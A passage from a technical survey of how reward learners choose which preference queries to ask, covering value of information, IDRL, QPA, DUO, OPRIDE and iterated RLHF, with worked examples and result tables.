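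The evidence from language data is less favourable. On PRISM, the method without the factor picked slightly better responses, scoring 68.76 compared with 68.45 in batches of 50. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design and saw no benefit for questions with two answers. An estimate of p from a few thousand labels and thousands of features may be too inaccurate to improve on a constant.

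## Asking what separates the policies that might be chosen

In the example with events A, B and C, optimal design selects the useful query once someone names the two policies to compare. Real tasks have too many policies to list, so a learner has to find a few that could still turn out best. These candidates stand in for the unknown policy that training will produce, and a query is useful if its answer helps the learner choose among them.

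### What an answer is worth

The value of information measures an answer by the return it is likely to add. Write E[G(π)] for the return the learner expects from policy π. The value of a query Q is then

value(Q) = E_y[max_π E[G(π) | y, Q]] − max_π E[G(π)],

the return expected from choosing a policy after the answer, minus the return expected from choosing one now.

In the example, both policies have an expected return of zero before any answer. An answer y to "B against C" moves the estimate of r_B to y/3 and the estimate of r_C to −y/3, so the policy that then looks better has an expected return of |y|/3. Since y has a variance of 3, |y| averages 1.38, and the query is worth 0.46 units of reward. The query "A against nothing" is worth zero because its answer cannot change which policy is chosen.

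The learner uses only the sign of y, so a person who simply picks B or C provides the same 0.46, even though a choice carries less information than a number.

Computing this value directly is expensive, because it requires finding the best policy for every possible answer to every candidate query. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for recommender systems that ask a user to pick a favourite from a set of products. Under very general assumptions, the most valuable set to ask about is also the best set to recommend, meaning the set from which the user's own pick has the highest expected utility. For two products x and x′ with utilities u(x) and u(x′), the system looks for the pair with the highest

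E[max(u(x), u(x′))],

and it doesn't have to work out what to recommend after each answer.

If the user never errs, the highest value of asking about a set equals the highest expected utility of a pick from a set. After the user picks a product, the system can recommend whatever now looks best, which is at least as good as the pick. Asking about a set is therefore worth at least as much as letting the user keep the pick. Conversely, the products that the system would recommend after each possible pick form a new set, and a user who chooses freely from it does at least as well as one who follows the recommendations. The highest expected utility of a pick is therefore at least as high as the highest value of asking.

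The shortcut works only if each item in a query is something the learner could finally choose. When applied to single events, the formula selects the useless question, "A against nothing", because E[max(r_A, 0)] is 0.80, while E[max(r_B, r_C)] for "B against C" is 0.56. Neither A alone nor the empty segment is a policy. If the query has to compare the trajectories of two different policies, the only option is A-then-B against A-then-C.

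Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, brought this score to reinforcement learning. In each round, a robot demonstrates one new trajectory, and a person says whether it beats the best one so far. The learner describes a trajectory u by the share of time it spends in various combinations of sensor and motor readings, and scores it as a weighted sum wᵀu. With u* for the best trajectory so far, the next policy to demonstrate is the one with the highest average value of

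max(wᵀu, wᵀu*),

over all weights w that are consistent with the earlier answers. A new trajectory scores well if it might be much better than u*. The risk that it is worse counts for little, because the learner can keep u*.

Averaging over all consistent weights takes too long, so Akrour and colleagues use two representative weight vectors, one under which the new trajectory wins and one under which it loses. This approximation worked well in an artificial ranking problem, but its advantage over random choice disappeared as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100. They also tested the method on driving an underpowered car up a hill and on choosing drug doses for simulated cancer patients. After about 15 comparisons, it matched a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. Neither test tried random queries, so the results show that a few comparisons can be enough, but not how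 much the choice of queries helped.

### Costly mistakes and changes of policy

A learner can look for two plausible rewards that would lead to a serious mistake if it confused them, instead of averaging over all plausible rewards. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) take two plausible weight vectors, find the best path for each, and calculate how badly each path does under the other vector, which is its regret. Their score is the sum of the two regrets, multiplied by the probabilities of both vectors. The person then compares the two paths.

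Two reward functions that differ only in the value of A have the same best policy, so their regret is zero and this score never leads to a question about A. If we measure regret as a difference in return, then in the example's highest-scoring pair, one function puts B one unit above C and the other puts C one unit above B. Functions with a wider gap would have more regret, but they would be too improbable to score higher.

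Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car to show why weights are a poor target. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the resulting paths fell into a few groups of nearly equal quality. In their simulations, choosing queries by maximum regret led to faster learning than earlier methods and produced easier questions, since two paths with high regret usually differ visibly. Lindner and colleagues got worse results from their own version of the method and could not find out why, because the original code was not public.

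In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) instead measure how much an answer would change the policy. A person rates a robot's attempts on a numerical scale. Daniel and colleagues prefer ratings because a comparison conveys at most one bit, while psychological experiments suggest that people can tell apart about 3 to 15 levels of a simple stimulus. For each candidate attempt, the learner assumes a rating somewhat above its prediction, retrains the policy as if a person had given that rating, and calculates the KL divergence between the old and new policies. It then requests a rating for the attempt with the largest divergence. This score is called expected policy divergence.

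This score also ignores A, but it has other weaknesses. Suppose the current policy goes to B. A high rating for B would change nothing, so B scores zero, even though a low rating would send the policy to C. A large change in behaviour may not increase the return, as when two different routes lead to the same reward. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the learner trains a new policy for every candidate query. Lindner and colleagues could run it only on their smaller tasks.

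### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify which differences between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f(r, r′) that is high when two reward functions are alike in the relevant way. The learner then selects the query after which two functions drawn from its belief will be most alike on average:

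score(Q) = Σ_y P(y | Q) · E[f(r, r′) | y, Q].

Suppose A is equally likely to be good or bad, and B is equally likely to be better or worse than C. That makes four possible reward functions. Let f be 1 if two functions have the same best policy and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5 before any answer. If answers are reliable, either query gives 0.69 nats of information about the reward. But an answer about A leaves the average of f at 0.5, while an answer about whether B is better than C raises it to 1, or to 0.82 if people err 10% of the time.

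Ellis and colleagues rearrange the formula so that the learner can score every query with one set of reward functions drawn from its current belief. If f compares how reward functions rank a fixed set of trajectories, the learner doesn't need to train any policies, whereas maximum regret requires the best trajectory for each reward function. The drawback is that two reward functions can rank most trajectories alike and still disagree about the best one.

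### Information Directed Reward Learning

Lindner and colleagues combine candidate policies with information gain in a method called Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL). They considered maximizing information about which policy is best, but this would require a belief over all possible policies. It could also waste queries on deciding between policies with nearly equal returns. IDRL therefore looks for information about the size of the difference between two returns. Each round has four steps:

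1. Draw several reward functions from the current belief and train a policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the query whose answer is expected to provide the most information about that difference.
4. Update the belief with the answer and, if there is time, update the candidates.

After the last query, the learner trains a final policy on its average estimate of the reward. Step 1 is a form of Thompson sampling, so a policy's chance of becoming a candidate is about equal to the probability the learner assigns to it being the best.

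With normally distributed beliefs, the second and third steps need only a little algebra. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the rewards and v the difference between the two policies' visitation distributions. The variance of the difference in return is vᵀΣv. If a query measures cᵀr with noise variance σ², its answer reduces that variance by

(vᵀΣc)² / (cᵀΣc + σ²).

The reduction does not depend on the answer, so the learner can calculate it before asking. In the example, choosing the query with the largest reduction gives the same query as c-optimality. The reduction is zero for "A against nothing" and 4/3 for "B against C", a gain of 0.55 nats.

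This score can still favour a query that would not change the decision. Suppose the learner already expects B to be worth 3 more than C, with the same variance as before. The information gain remains 0.55 nats, but the value of the answer drops from 0.46 to about 0.002. Drawing new candidates reduces this problem, because the policy that goes to C is now best under only 1.7% of plausible reward functions. Five draws will include it about 8% of the time. Usually all five candidates will go to B, so the learner will not ask for the comparison. A learner that keeps its old candidates may still ask for it.

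### Results in control tasks

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated tasks with simulated answers. The clearest results come from two corridor tasks, in which a swimming robot or a four-legged "ant" must move to a goal and stop there. The answer to each query was a numerical rating of one clip, and the candidate clips came from an exploration policy that moved along the whole corridor. The table shows the regret of the trained policy after 20 queries, with standard errors of at most about 1.

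| How the learner chose queries | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the best clip so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, 20 updates of the candidates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 |

The reward model from IDRL was accurate enough in the parts of the corridor that affected the choice of policy, though not necessarily more accurate overall. IDRL first selected clips near the start, where the early policies stayed, and then clips further along as the policies began to move. The other methods spread their queries over the whole corridor.

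The full version took about 40 hours, while the other methods took two to three. Computing the candidates only once, at the start, cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, and IDRL still had lower regret than the other methods. Four updates kept most of the benefit for the swimmer but more than doubled the regret for the ant. The extra computing may be worthwhile if each label requires a specialist's judgment, but labels are much cheaper when a contractor can compare two clips in a few seconds.

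IDRL also found better policies with fewer queries in small gridworlds, even though its reward estimates usually had a larger average error over the whole grid. In a simulated driving task, it did only slightly better than choosing queries by information gain on the reward. One likely reason is that the pool of candidate queries already excluded many useless ones, since each query compared two policies that were each optimal for some reward function.

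For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues trained a neural reward model and represented uncertainty only in the weights of its last layer. They kept three candidate policies and continued training them instead of starting again after each answer. They tested this version on eight standard robot tasks, with 1,400 comparisons and five runs per task. IDRL learned faster on average, but not on every task. It was clearly better on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and about equal to the other methods on the two-legged Walker2d. On HalfCheetah it did worse than random choice, even though that was the only task they had used to tune its settings.

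These averages also mix the effects of the score and the candidate pool, because IDRL could ask about behaviour from its candidate policies, while the other methods could ask only about the current policy's. Removing the candidates' behaviour from the pool usually made IDRL worse but helped on the version of Swimmer in this set. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation came from which queries were available. This version took about 80 hours per run, four times as long as the others.

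### Comparing two sampled policies

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), which chooses queries without scoring them. PSPL draws two models from the learner's belief, each with a reward function and a description of how actions change the state. The learner computes the best policy for each model, runs each policy once and asks a person which trajectory is better. PSPL therefore learns how the environment works at the same time as the reward, whereas IDRL assumes that the learner can easily try things out.

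Two draws often lead to the same policy. In the example this happens half the time, and the query is then wasted because both trajectories are identical. Once the learner is 90% sure which policy is better, two draws lead to different policies only 18% of the time. With five draws, as in IDRL, at least two differ 94% of the time at first and 41% once the learner is 90% sure, but the learner has to train more policies for each query.

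Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on the final policy's regret that falls with the square root of the number of queries. If a reliable person made the comparisons in an initial dataset, the bound also falls exponentially with the number of those comparisons. This exponential fall looks too favourable, because forty comparisons from a nearly perfect judge shrink the bound about a hundredfold, whatever the size of the environment, and the formula contains no direct measure of how much of it the comparisons cover.

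For larger problems, the method approximates a draw by refitting the model after randomly leaving out about a quarter of the new answers and 40% of the initial ones. On two small control tasks, this version had lower regret than two earlier methods, although one of those did not use the initial comparisons. It also led to higher final rewards than the earlier method that did use them when generating images from text. Neither test included IDRL or random pairs of trajectories, so it is unclear how much the choice of queries contributed.

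### Choosing from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the learner cannot produce new behaviour and has to choose its queries from existing recordings. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, train several reward models and, for each one, a value function, which estimates the return that can still be earned from a given state. They then pick the two recorded trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, and the two value functions V₁ and V₂, with the largest

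|[V₁(τ₁) − V₂(τ₁)] − [V₁(τ₂) − V₂(τ₂)]|.

If V₁ gives the trajectories values of 8 and 5 and V₂ gives them 4 and 7, the score is 6, because the first trajectory is better by 3 under V₁ and worse by 3 under V₂. If V₂ gives them 4 and 1 instead, the score is zero, because both values are 4 lower than under V₁ and this shared difference cancels, as uncertainty about A does.

Their theoretical analysis considers only policies that are best under some plausible reward, but the practical version considers any pair of recorded trajectories. So if one trajectory passes through A and another avoids it, disagreement about A counts in full, even if every good policy passes through A.

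OPRIDE also makes training more cautious by giving less weight to future rewards where the value functions disagree most. To isolate the effect of the query rule, Yang and colleagues kept this feature and varied only the rule. The table shows normalized scores on seven simulated robot-arm tasks.

| Task | Random | Disagreement | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
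| Pressing a button | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Closing a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
| Closing a faucet | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 56.8 | 83.5 |

Choosing queries by disagreement among reward models did no better than choosing them at random, while OPRIDE did best on every task. The peg insertion and sweeping tasks accounted for about two thirds of OPRIDE's advantage over random choice.

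Yang and colleagues also compared OPRIDE with IDRL on ten robot-arm tasks, with ten queries each. OPRIDE's scores on the individual tasks average 67.3, though the paper gives 65.3. IDRL averaged 57.0, and a method that chose queries by disagreement averaged 30.4. On six maze tasks, the averages were 56.8 for OPRIDE, 52.8 for IDRL and 27.1 for disagreement. OPRIDE's lead over IDRL may come partly from its cautious training rather than from how it chooses queries.

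The recordings can also account for much of a score. When Yang and colleagues set every reward to zero on a pushing task, the trained policy scored 57.5, compared with 59.1 for OPRIDE and 30.7 for IDRL. Training on a fixed dataset tends to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which may already be good. The sweeping task is a better test of the labels, because the policy trained with zero rewards scored only 29.0 there, compared with 78.5 for OPRIDE.

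### When the best policy is not a candidate

IDRL assumes that the candidates include an optimal policy. If they don't, the learner can resolve every difference among them and still return a poor policy, and the variances it calculates won't reveal the problem. Lindner and colleagues do not test this failure directly, but it could arise in several ways.

The draws may miss the policy. If a policy is best under 5% of plausible reward functions, five draws will miss it 77% of the time. Drawing five new candidates for each of 20 queries would reduce that chance to 0.6% if the belief stayed the same. This may partly explain why regret rose in the corridor tasks when the candidates changed less often.

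Drawing more reward functions will not help if the reward model cannot express the true reward. If the model can only multiply length by a fixed number, as in the earlier example, a candidate will write as much as possible when the multiplier is positive and as little as possible when it is negative, so no candidate will aim for the 200 words that people prefer.

Training can also fail. If a robot never discovers how to open a door during training, the resulting candidate policy won't go through it, even if the sampled reward function gives a high reward for what lies behind the door. Neural versions are more prone to this problem because they keep only a few candidates and train each one for a limited time.

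A related problem is that IDRL can leave out compromise policies. Suppose policy X earns 1 under one plausible reward function and 0 under another, policy Y earns 0 and 1, respectively, and policy M earns 0.9 under both. If the two functions are equally likely, M has the highest expected return, but it never becomes a candidate because X or Y is better under each function. The difference in return between X and Y is large and uncertain, which makes it a target for IDRL's queries. However, a perfectly reliable answer would raise the expected return only from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 0.1, compared with 0.5 if M did not exist.

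If the candidates included the policy trained on the average reward, M would be part of the comparison. As with optimal design, reserving some queries for behaviour from outside the candidate set could help expose the other failures.

### More than one environment

A learner that asks only what separates the candidates in one environment may learn little that is useful in another. Suppose the designer later reuses the reward model in an environment where one policy passes through A and the other does nothing. There, the answer about A, which was worthless in the first environment, would be worth 0.71, and the answer to "B against C" would be worth nothing. If the learner has only one query and may face either environment, asking about A is better when the chance of the new environment exceeds about 39%.

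Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalizes, and suggest choosing queries for a whole distribution of environments. Ellis and colleagues come closer to this by letting f measure agreement on trajectories from the environment where the reward model will be used. They tested the idea in three settings, with simulated answers:

- an artificial problem in which ten of 15 features change their distribution
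- a feeding robot, where the questions concern one type of arm and the designer wants a reward for another
- online comments, where the questions come from a forum about pets' health and the reward model has to judge comments about philosophy

In all three, their queries produced reward models that agreed better with the true reward in the new setting than information gain's queries did. They did not train policies there, so the effect on return is unknown. Information gain had no access to the new setting, which may explain much of the difference. A comparison with EPIG, which can use the same target distribution, would show whether matching behaviour works better than predicting answers on that distribution.

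## Asking about the current policy, round after round

Methods such as IDRL spend most of their computing time training candidate policies. Using the current policy in place of the later one takes far less computation. The learner draws its queries from the policy's latest behaviour, updates the reward model and then the policy, and repeats the process with the new behaviour. The target distribution changes with the policy, so nobody has to predict it. The drawback is that the labels always describe the behaviour of a policy that training is about to change.

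### Query-Policy Alignment

Many methods for simulated robots reuse experience from earlier versions of the policy to save simulation time. If the learner also draws its queries from this experience, the queries can show behaviour that the policy no longer produces. Hu and colleagues call this problem query-policy misalignment. In their example, a robot is trying to pick up blocks, but the person's answers only teach it not to hurt anyone, which is sound advice but doesn't help it pick up the blocks.

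Their remedy, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), changes about 20 lines of code in PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the policy and save its trajectories twice, once in a store of past experience and once in a small buffer that keeps only the latest ten.
2. At fixed intervals, draw random pairs of 50-step segments from the small buffer and ask a person which is better.
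3. Cut each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter snippets with the same label, and fit a single reward model to the labels from all rounds so far.
4. Use the new reward model to recalculate the reward of every stored step.
5. Update the Q-function, which estimates the return from taking an action in a state and then following the policy. Half of the data for this update comes from the full store and half from the small buffer. Then adjust the policy towards actions with high Q-values.

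The reward model should be most accurate on recent behaviour, and the split in the last step makes the Q-function accurate there too. Once the labels run out, the learner returns to sampling uniformly from the full replay buffer.

PEBBLE already limits its queries to the latest 100 trajectories, and QPA shortens that window to 10. For the robot-arm tasks, Hu and colleagues used 30 or 60.

### Which gains come from the queries

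In the simplest test, a point has to cross a square to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The true reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, and the learner gets eight labels, one at a time, on five-step segments. The first query is random. Hu and colleagues compared three rules for choosing later queries: random choice from all stored behaviour, disagreement among reward models, and choice from recent behaviour only. Choosing from recent behaviour led to the fastest learning. The other two rules typically selected segments from places that the current policy no longer visited.

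For three walking and running tasks, Hu and colleagues also calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried segments. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE's queries and much higher for queries from the small buffer. Changing only PEBBLE's queries improved returns considerably. However, PEBBLE chose its queries by disagreement, while QPA chose at random, so this comparison changed the acquisition score as well as the candidate pool. The likelihoods are also an incomplete measure of misalignment, because they measure how likely the policy is to take the same actions in those states, but not how likely it is to reach them.

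Varying the size of QPA's buffer is a cleaner test, since QPA chooses segments from the buffer at random whatever its size. With 50 trajectories instead of ten, QPA lost its advantage on a task where a four-legged robot must run. Reducing the buffer to five trajectories didn't always help, possibly because segments from so few trajectories look alike.

Hu and colleagues added QPA's parts to PEBBLE one at a time. Recent queries helped by themselves, but the full gain also required the split in value learning. Cutting labelled pairs into snippets usually helped. The next table shows the effect of all three changes together, so only part of the gain in it comes from the choice of queries. It lists final returns, or success rates for the three robot-arm tasks, with standard deviations over five runs. SURF is a version of PEBBLE that also trains the reward model on its own confident predictions.

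| Task (number of labels) | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk (100) | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Walker-run (100) | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 ± 22 |
| Cheetah-run (100) | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped-walk (1,000) | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Quadruped-run (1,000) | 410 ± 114 | 431 ± 94 | 496 ± 139 | 660 ± 129 |
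| Humanoid-stand (10,000) | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Door-unlock (2,000) | 74% ± 38 | 51% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% ± 0 |
| Drawer-open (3,000) | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 | 65% ± 43 | 92% ± 17 |
| Door-open (3,000) | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% ± 0 |

QPA has the highest average of the three preference methods on each of the nine tasks. If the methods were equally good, that would happen about once in 20,000 trials. The size of the advantage on any one task is much less certain. On Walker-walk, QPA leads PEBBLE by 414, over four times the standard error of the difference. On Walker-run, it leads SURF by 67, less than one standard error. On the robot-arm tasks, it leads PEBBLE by only five to seven percentage points.

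The advantage over SURF on Walker-walk also depends on the number of labels. It is 128 with 60 labels and 192 with 100, but only 32 with 150.

A program answered the queries in all these runs. In a small test on Cheetah-run where two people answered instead, with 100 labels, QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The robot trained on their answers also ran more naturally than the robot trained on the program's answers, which sometimes rolled over. The program rewarded only forward speed, so it ranked a robot sliding forward while lying down above one standing still.

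### What labels on current behaviour leave out

Hu and colleagues justify the method with an error bound. Suppose the reward model's average error on the current policy's behaviour is at most ε, and the Q-function's average fitting error there is at most δ. Then the average error in the estimated Q-values is at most

ε/(1 − γ) + δ.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in the Q-values.

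The proof follows the reward error one step ahead, multiplies it by γ, and repeats, assuming that the next state and action have the same distribution as the current ones. This holds for a stationary distribution but not generally for a discounted visitation distribution, which gives early steps more weight. Suppose a policy follows a fixed path and the reward model is wrong only at step 300, counting from zero. The error carries back to the Q-values at all earlier steps, and with γ = 0.99 their weighted average error is 301ε, which exceeds the bound of 100ε.

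A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only the current policy. To improve that policy, the learner has to compare the policy's actions with the alternatives, but the bound doesn't cover those alternatives or the policy after the next update.

In the example with events A, B and C, suppose the current policy passes through A to C. Its trajectories never include B, so "B against C" is not in the candidate pool. If the learner could ask about "C against nothing", the answer would be worth 0.28 units of reward, compared with 0.46 for "B against C". Unlimited answers about C would be worth 0.40, compared with 0.56 for unlimited answers to "B against C". The learner can ask about B only if C turns out so bad that the policy switches.

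Driss and colleagues make this objection to QPA, arguing that it leaves blind spots in the reward model and can trap the policy in a local optimum. Hu and colleagues have some contrary evidence. When they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the full store of experience to encourage exploration, performance on the walking and running tasks fell. This is good evidence against using labels on old behaviour, but it does not show that exploration is useless, because the store consists mostly of what earlier and usually worse policies did. It contains better behaviour only by chance. In the example, it would contain B only if an earlier policy had gone there.

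QPA's buffer contains some alternatives to the policy's usual behaviour, because the underlying training algorithm rewards the policy for acting somewhat randomly. When Hu and colleagues removed that incentive, performance suffered. Random variation may be enough to find a slightly better way of walking, but it is less likely to find a different route through a maze.

The labels also lag behind the policy. On Walker-walk, the policy keeps training through the 20,000 steps of experience between each of the ten batches of ten labels. After the last batch, it trains against a reward model that no longer changes. On the four-legged tasks, QPA at first learned faster than a policy trained on the true reward, but its progress stalled after labelling ended.

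### Recent behaviour that is also uncertain and varied

QPA picks queries at random from recent behaviour, so an acquisition score might still improve it. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) selects queries that are on-policy (likely under the current policy), uncertain and diverse.

In one method, the learner measures how on-policy a stored trajectory is by adding up the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to its actions. It then subtracts the average over the store, divides by the standard deviation and sets negative results to zero. It samples trajectories in proportion to the resulting scores. If three trajectories have standardized scores of −1, 0.5 and 1.5, it picks them with probabilities of 0, 25% and 75%. An old trajectory can therefore still supply queries if the current policy would behave the same way.

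Next, the learner cuts these trajectories into segments, pairs them at random and discards every pair for which its three reward models all predict the same winner. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. DUO would discard the earlier query about the walk and the crawl because both reward models already prefer the walk, although ranking by ordinary disagreement would favour that query. Discarding it saves a label if only the order matters, but an answer could still have improved the estimate of how much better the walk is.

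To avoid repetition within a batch, the learner represents each remaining pair by its predicted reward difference at each time step, clusters similar pairs, and selects one pair from each cluster to query. The number of clusters depends on the data, so batch size varies.

Feng and colleagues compared DUO with QPA, PEBBLE, SURF and two other methods on three walking and running tasks and four robot-arm tasks. DUO had the best final performance on five of the seven tasks. It finished slightly behind QPA on Cheetah-run. On Door-open, all the methods finished about equal, though DUO learned faster and needed only about 2,760 queries.

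Part of this advantage could come from timing. DUO often uses fewer queries per batch, so the same number of labels lasts longer into training. Feng and colleagues checked this on Quadruped-walk by spreading the other methods' labelling over a similar period. All of them improved, but DUO still did best.

Removing any one of the three criteria lowered performance. So uncertainty seems to help once the queries concern current behaviour, which supports the idea that disagreement often fails to beat random choice partly because the queries concern old behaviour. This evidence is indirect, however, because DUO's uncertainty score also differs from the usual one. DUO did slightly worse than QPA when the simulated judge sometimes gave wrong answers. In a test with one person and 150 queries per method, a four-legged robot trained with DUO stood and waved a hind leg in all ten trials, while one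 trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand.

### When to spend the labels

Drawing queries at random from everything in the store favours old behaviour even if labels arrive at a constant rate. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) derives the size of this effect. If training produces n trajectories in all, and the later member of a pair is the m-th, the pair's expected number of labels is proportional to

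n/(m − 1) − 1.

With 100 trajectories, this is 9 if the later member is the 11th, 1 if it is the 51st and 0.11 if it is the 91st. The early pair is available for almost every draw, while the late pair is available only near the end, when there are thousands of others to draw from. The paper proposes a labelling schedule that gives every pair the same expected number of labels. This removes the bias, but the later policy may not need equal coverage of the whole history.

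Asking more questions early makes the bias worse unless the learner also restricts the pool. One common schedule makes the query rate proportional to T/(t + T), where t is the time since the start and T is a constant, so the rate has halved by t = T and fallen to a tenth by t = 9T. Early labels help the policy start improving and have the longest time to benefit it, but they describe the behaviour it is most likely to stop producing. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), which learns from ratings, combines frequent early feedback with a pool of the latest 50 trajectories. It draws some queries from trajectories with high predicted returns, so the ratings include promising behaviour.

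The evidence doesn't favour early labelling. The schedule made little difference in most of the tests by Lee and colleagues, but they judged both early-heavy and late-heavy schedules less effective than a constant rate. Feng and colleagues saw an improvement when they stretched the labelling period, though they tested this on only one task. Their result suggests that continuing to ask for long enough matters more than finding the best rate for each stage.

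### Repeated rounds with language models

Developers of language models usually repeat the process in rounds, each with new comparisons of the latest model's responses. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better response in each pair. The policy trained against reward models with 70 million parameters.

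One version of the experiment separates the effect of newer behaviour from that of more labels. Wolf and colleagues trained each reward model on only the latest 1,000 labels and restarted the policy each time from the instruction-trained model. In the first round, the gold reward turned negative once the KL divergence from that model passed about 200 nats. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even past that point. Both rounds used the same number of labels, so the improvement seems to come from labelling the behaviour of an optimized policy. This version had only four runs, compared with eight for the others.

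Training on the labels from all rounds worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round it used four times as many labels. A sample of 1,000 labels from all rounds did slightly better than the latest 1,000, so the older labels did no harm. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that queries about old behaviour lower performance, because their old queries replaced new ones. Keeping old labels, as QPA also does, doesn't reduce the number of new queries. A sensible rule is therefore to ask about recent behaviour without discarding earlier answers.

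The gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of learned and gold rewards during each round. The distributions became more alike until the policy's responses resembled the labelled ones, then diverged again as the policy moved further away. Each new set of labels had reduced the learned reward's error on the previous policy's responses, but training then produced responses unlike those.

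The starting point of each round also made a large difference. Restarting from the instruction-trained model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from an average of the two models' parameters led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one, although larger reward models benefited more from being combined.

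In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the lag without new labels. Their reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response, and it is updated after every training step. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the method raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over ordinary training. But each update treats the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest as the winner and loser. If it scores a bad response highest, the update will reinforce the mistake, and only a new judgment from outside could correct it.

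### Oscillation and concentration

Repeated training can go wrong even if every round uses the true preference probabilities. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove this for identity preference optimization, a one-stage method like direct preference optimization. If the KL penalty has strength β, each round produces the policy

π_next(y) ∝ ρ(y) · exp(w(y)/β).

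Here w(y) is the probability that response y beats a random response from the sampling distribution, and ρ is the reference policy. The developer controls both the sampling distribution and the reference policy. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference policy is proportional to π^α · π_ref^(1−α), so it stays fixed when α = 0 and equals the current policy when α = 1.

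If preferences form a cycle, the policy can chase them forever. Chen and colleagues consider three responses that each beat the next with probability ½ + a. The policy that gives all three equal probability is unstable, and nearby policies oscillate around it, when

α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

In the earlier example with three people, each response beats the next by two votes to one, so a = 1/6. With a fixed reference and all responses sampled from the current policy, the policy oscillates when β is below about 0.096. Taking half of the responses from a fixed source lowers this threshold to 0.048, while setting α to 0.9 raises it to 0.22. With α = 1, the equal policy is unstable at any β. A separate theorem guarantees convergence from any starting policy if the updates are gentle enough. In this example, with λ = 1 and α = 0, that requires β to exceed 0.144.

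When preferences have no cycles, the danger is that the policy concentrates on a single response. Chen and colleagues prove this for strongly transitive preferences, where X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y or Y beats Z. All Bradley-Terry preferences have this property. Suppose there are two responses, the better one wins 70% of the time, β is 0.1, and the original reference gives them equal probability. With a fixed reference, the policy eventually writes the better response 88% of the time. With α = 0.9, the preference advantage accumulates over rounds, and the policy eventually writes the other response about once in 500 million times. The long-run effect is the same as dividing the KL penalty by ten. With α = 1, the other response eventually disappears.

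The theorem assumes the preferences are known exactly, so concentrating on the better response is not a mistake in itself. But the policy stops producing a response that 30% of people prefer, along with the varied responses that later queries would need. If the preferences are estimated, it could also concentrate on the worse response. The remedies are a stronger KL penalty, a reference policy that stays closer to the original model, and a smaller share of responses from the current policy. Wolf and colleagues' results fit this analysis. Continuing from the latest policy corresponds to α = 1, because each round's KL penalty then refers to that policy, and the responses became less varied.

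In their experiments, Chen and colleagues apply the formula repeatedly to sets of four responses, with preferences derived from human ratings in the HelpSteer dataset. They found 118 sets with cycles and 4,924 with strongly transitive preferences. Raising α or λ/β made the sets with cycles oscillate more and the strongly transitive sets more concentrated. The experiments are numerical calculations and involve no language model training. The method of deriving preferences picks a quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, at random for each comparison, so it can also create cycles that no individual rater would have.

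### Alignment collapse

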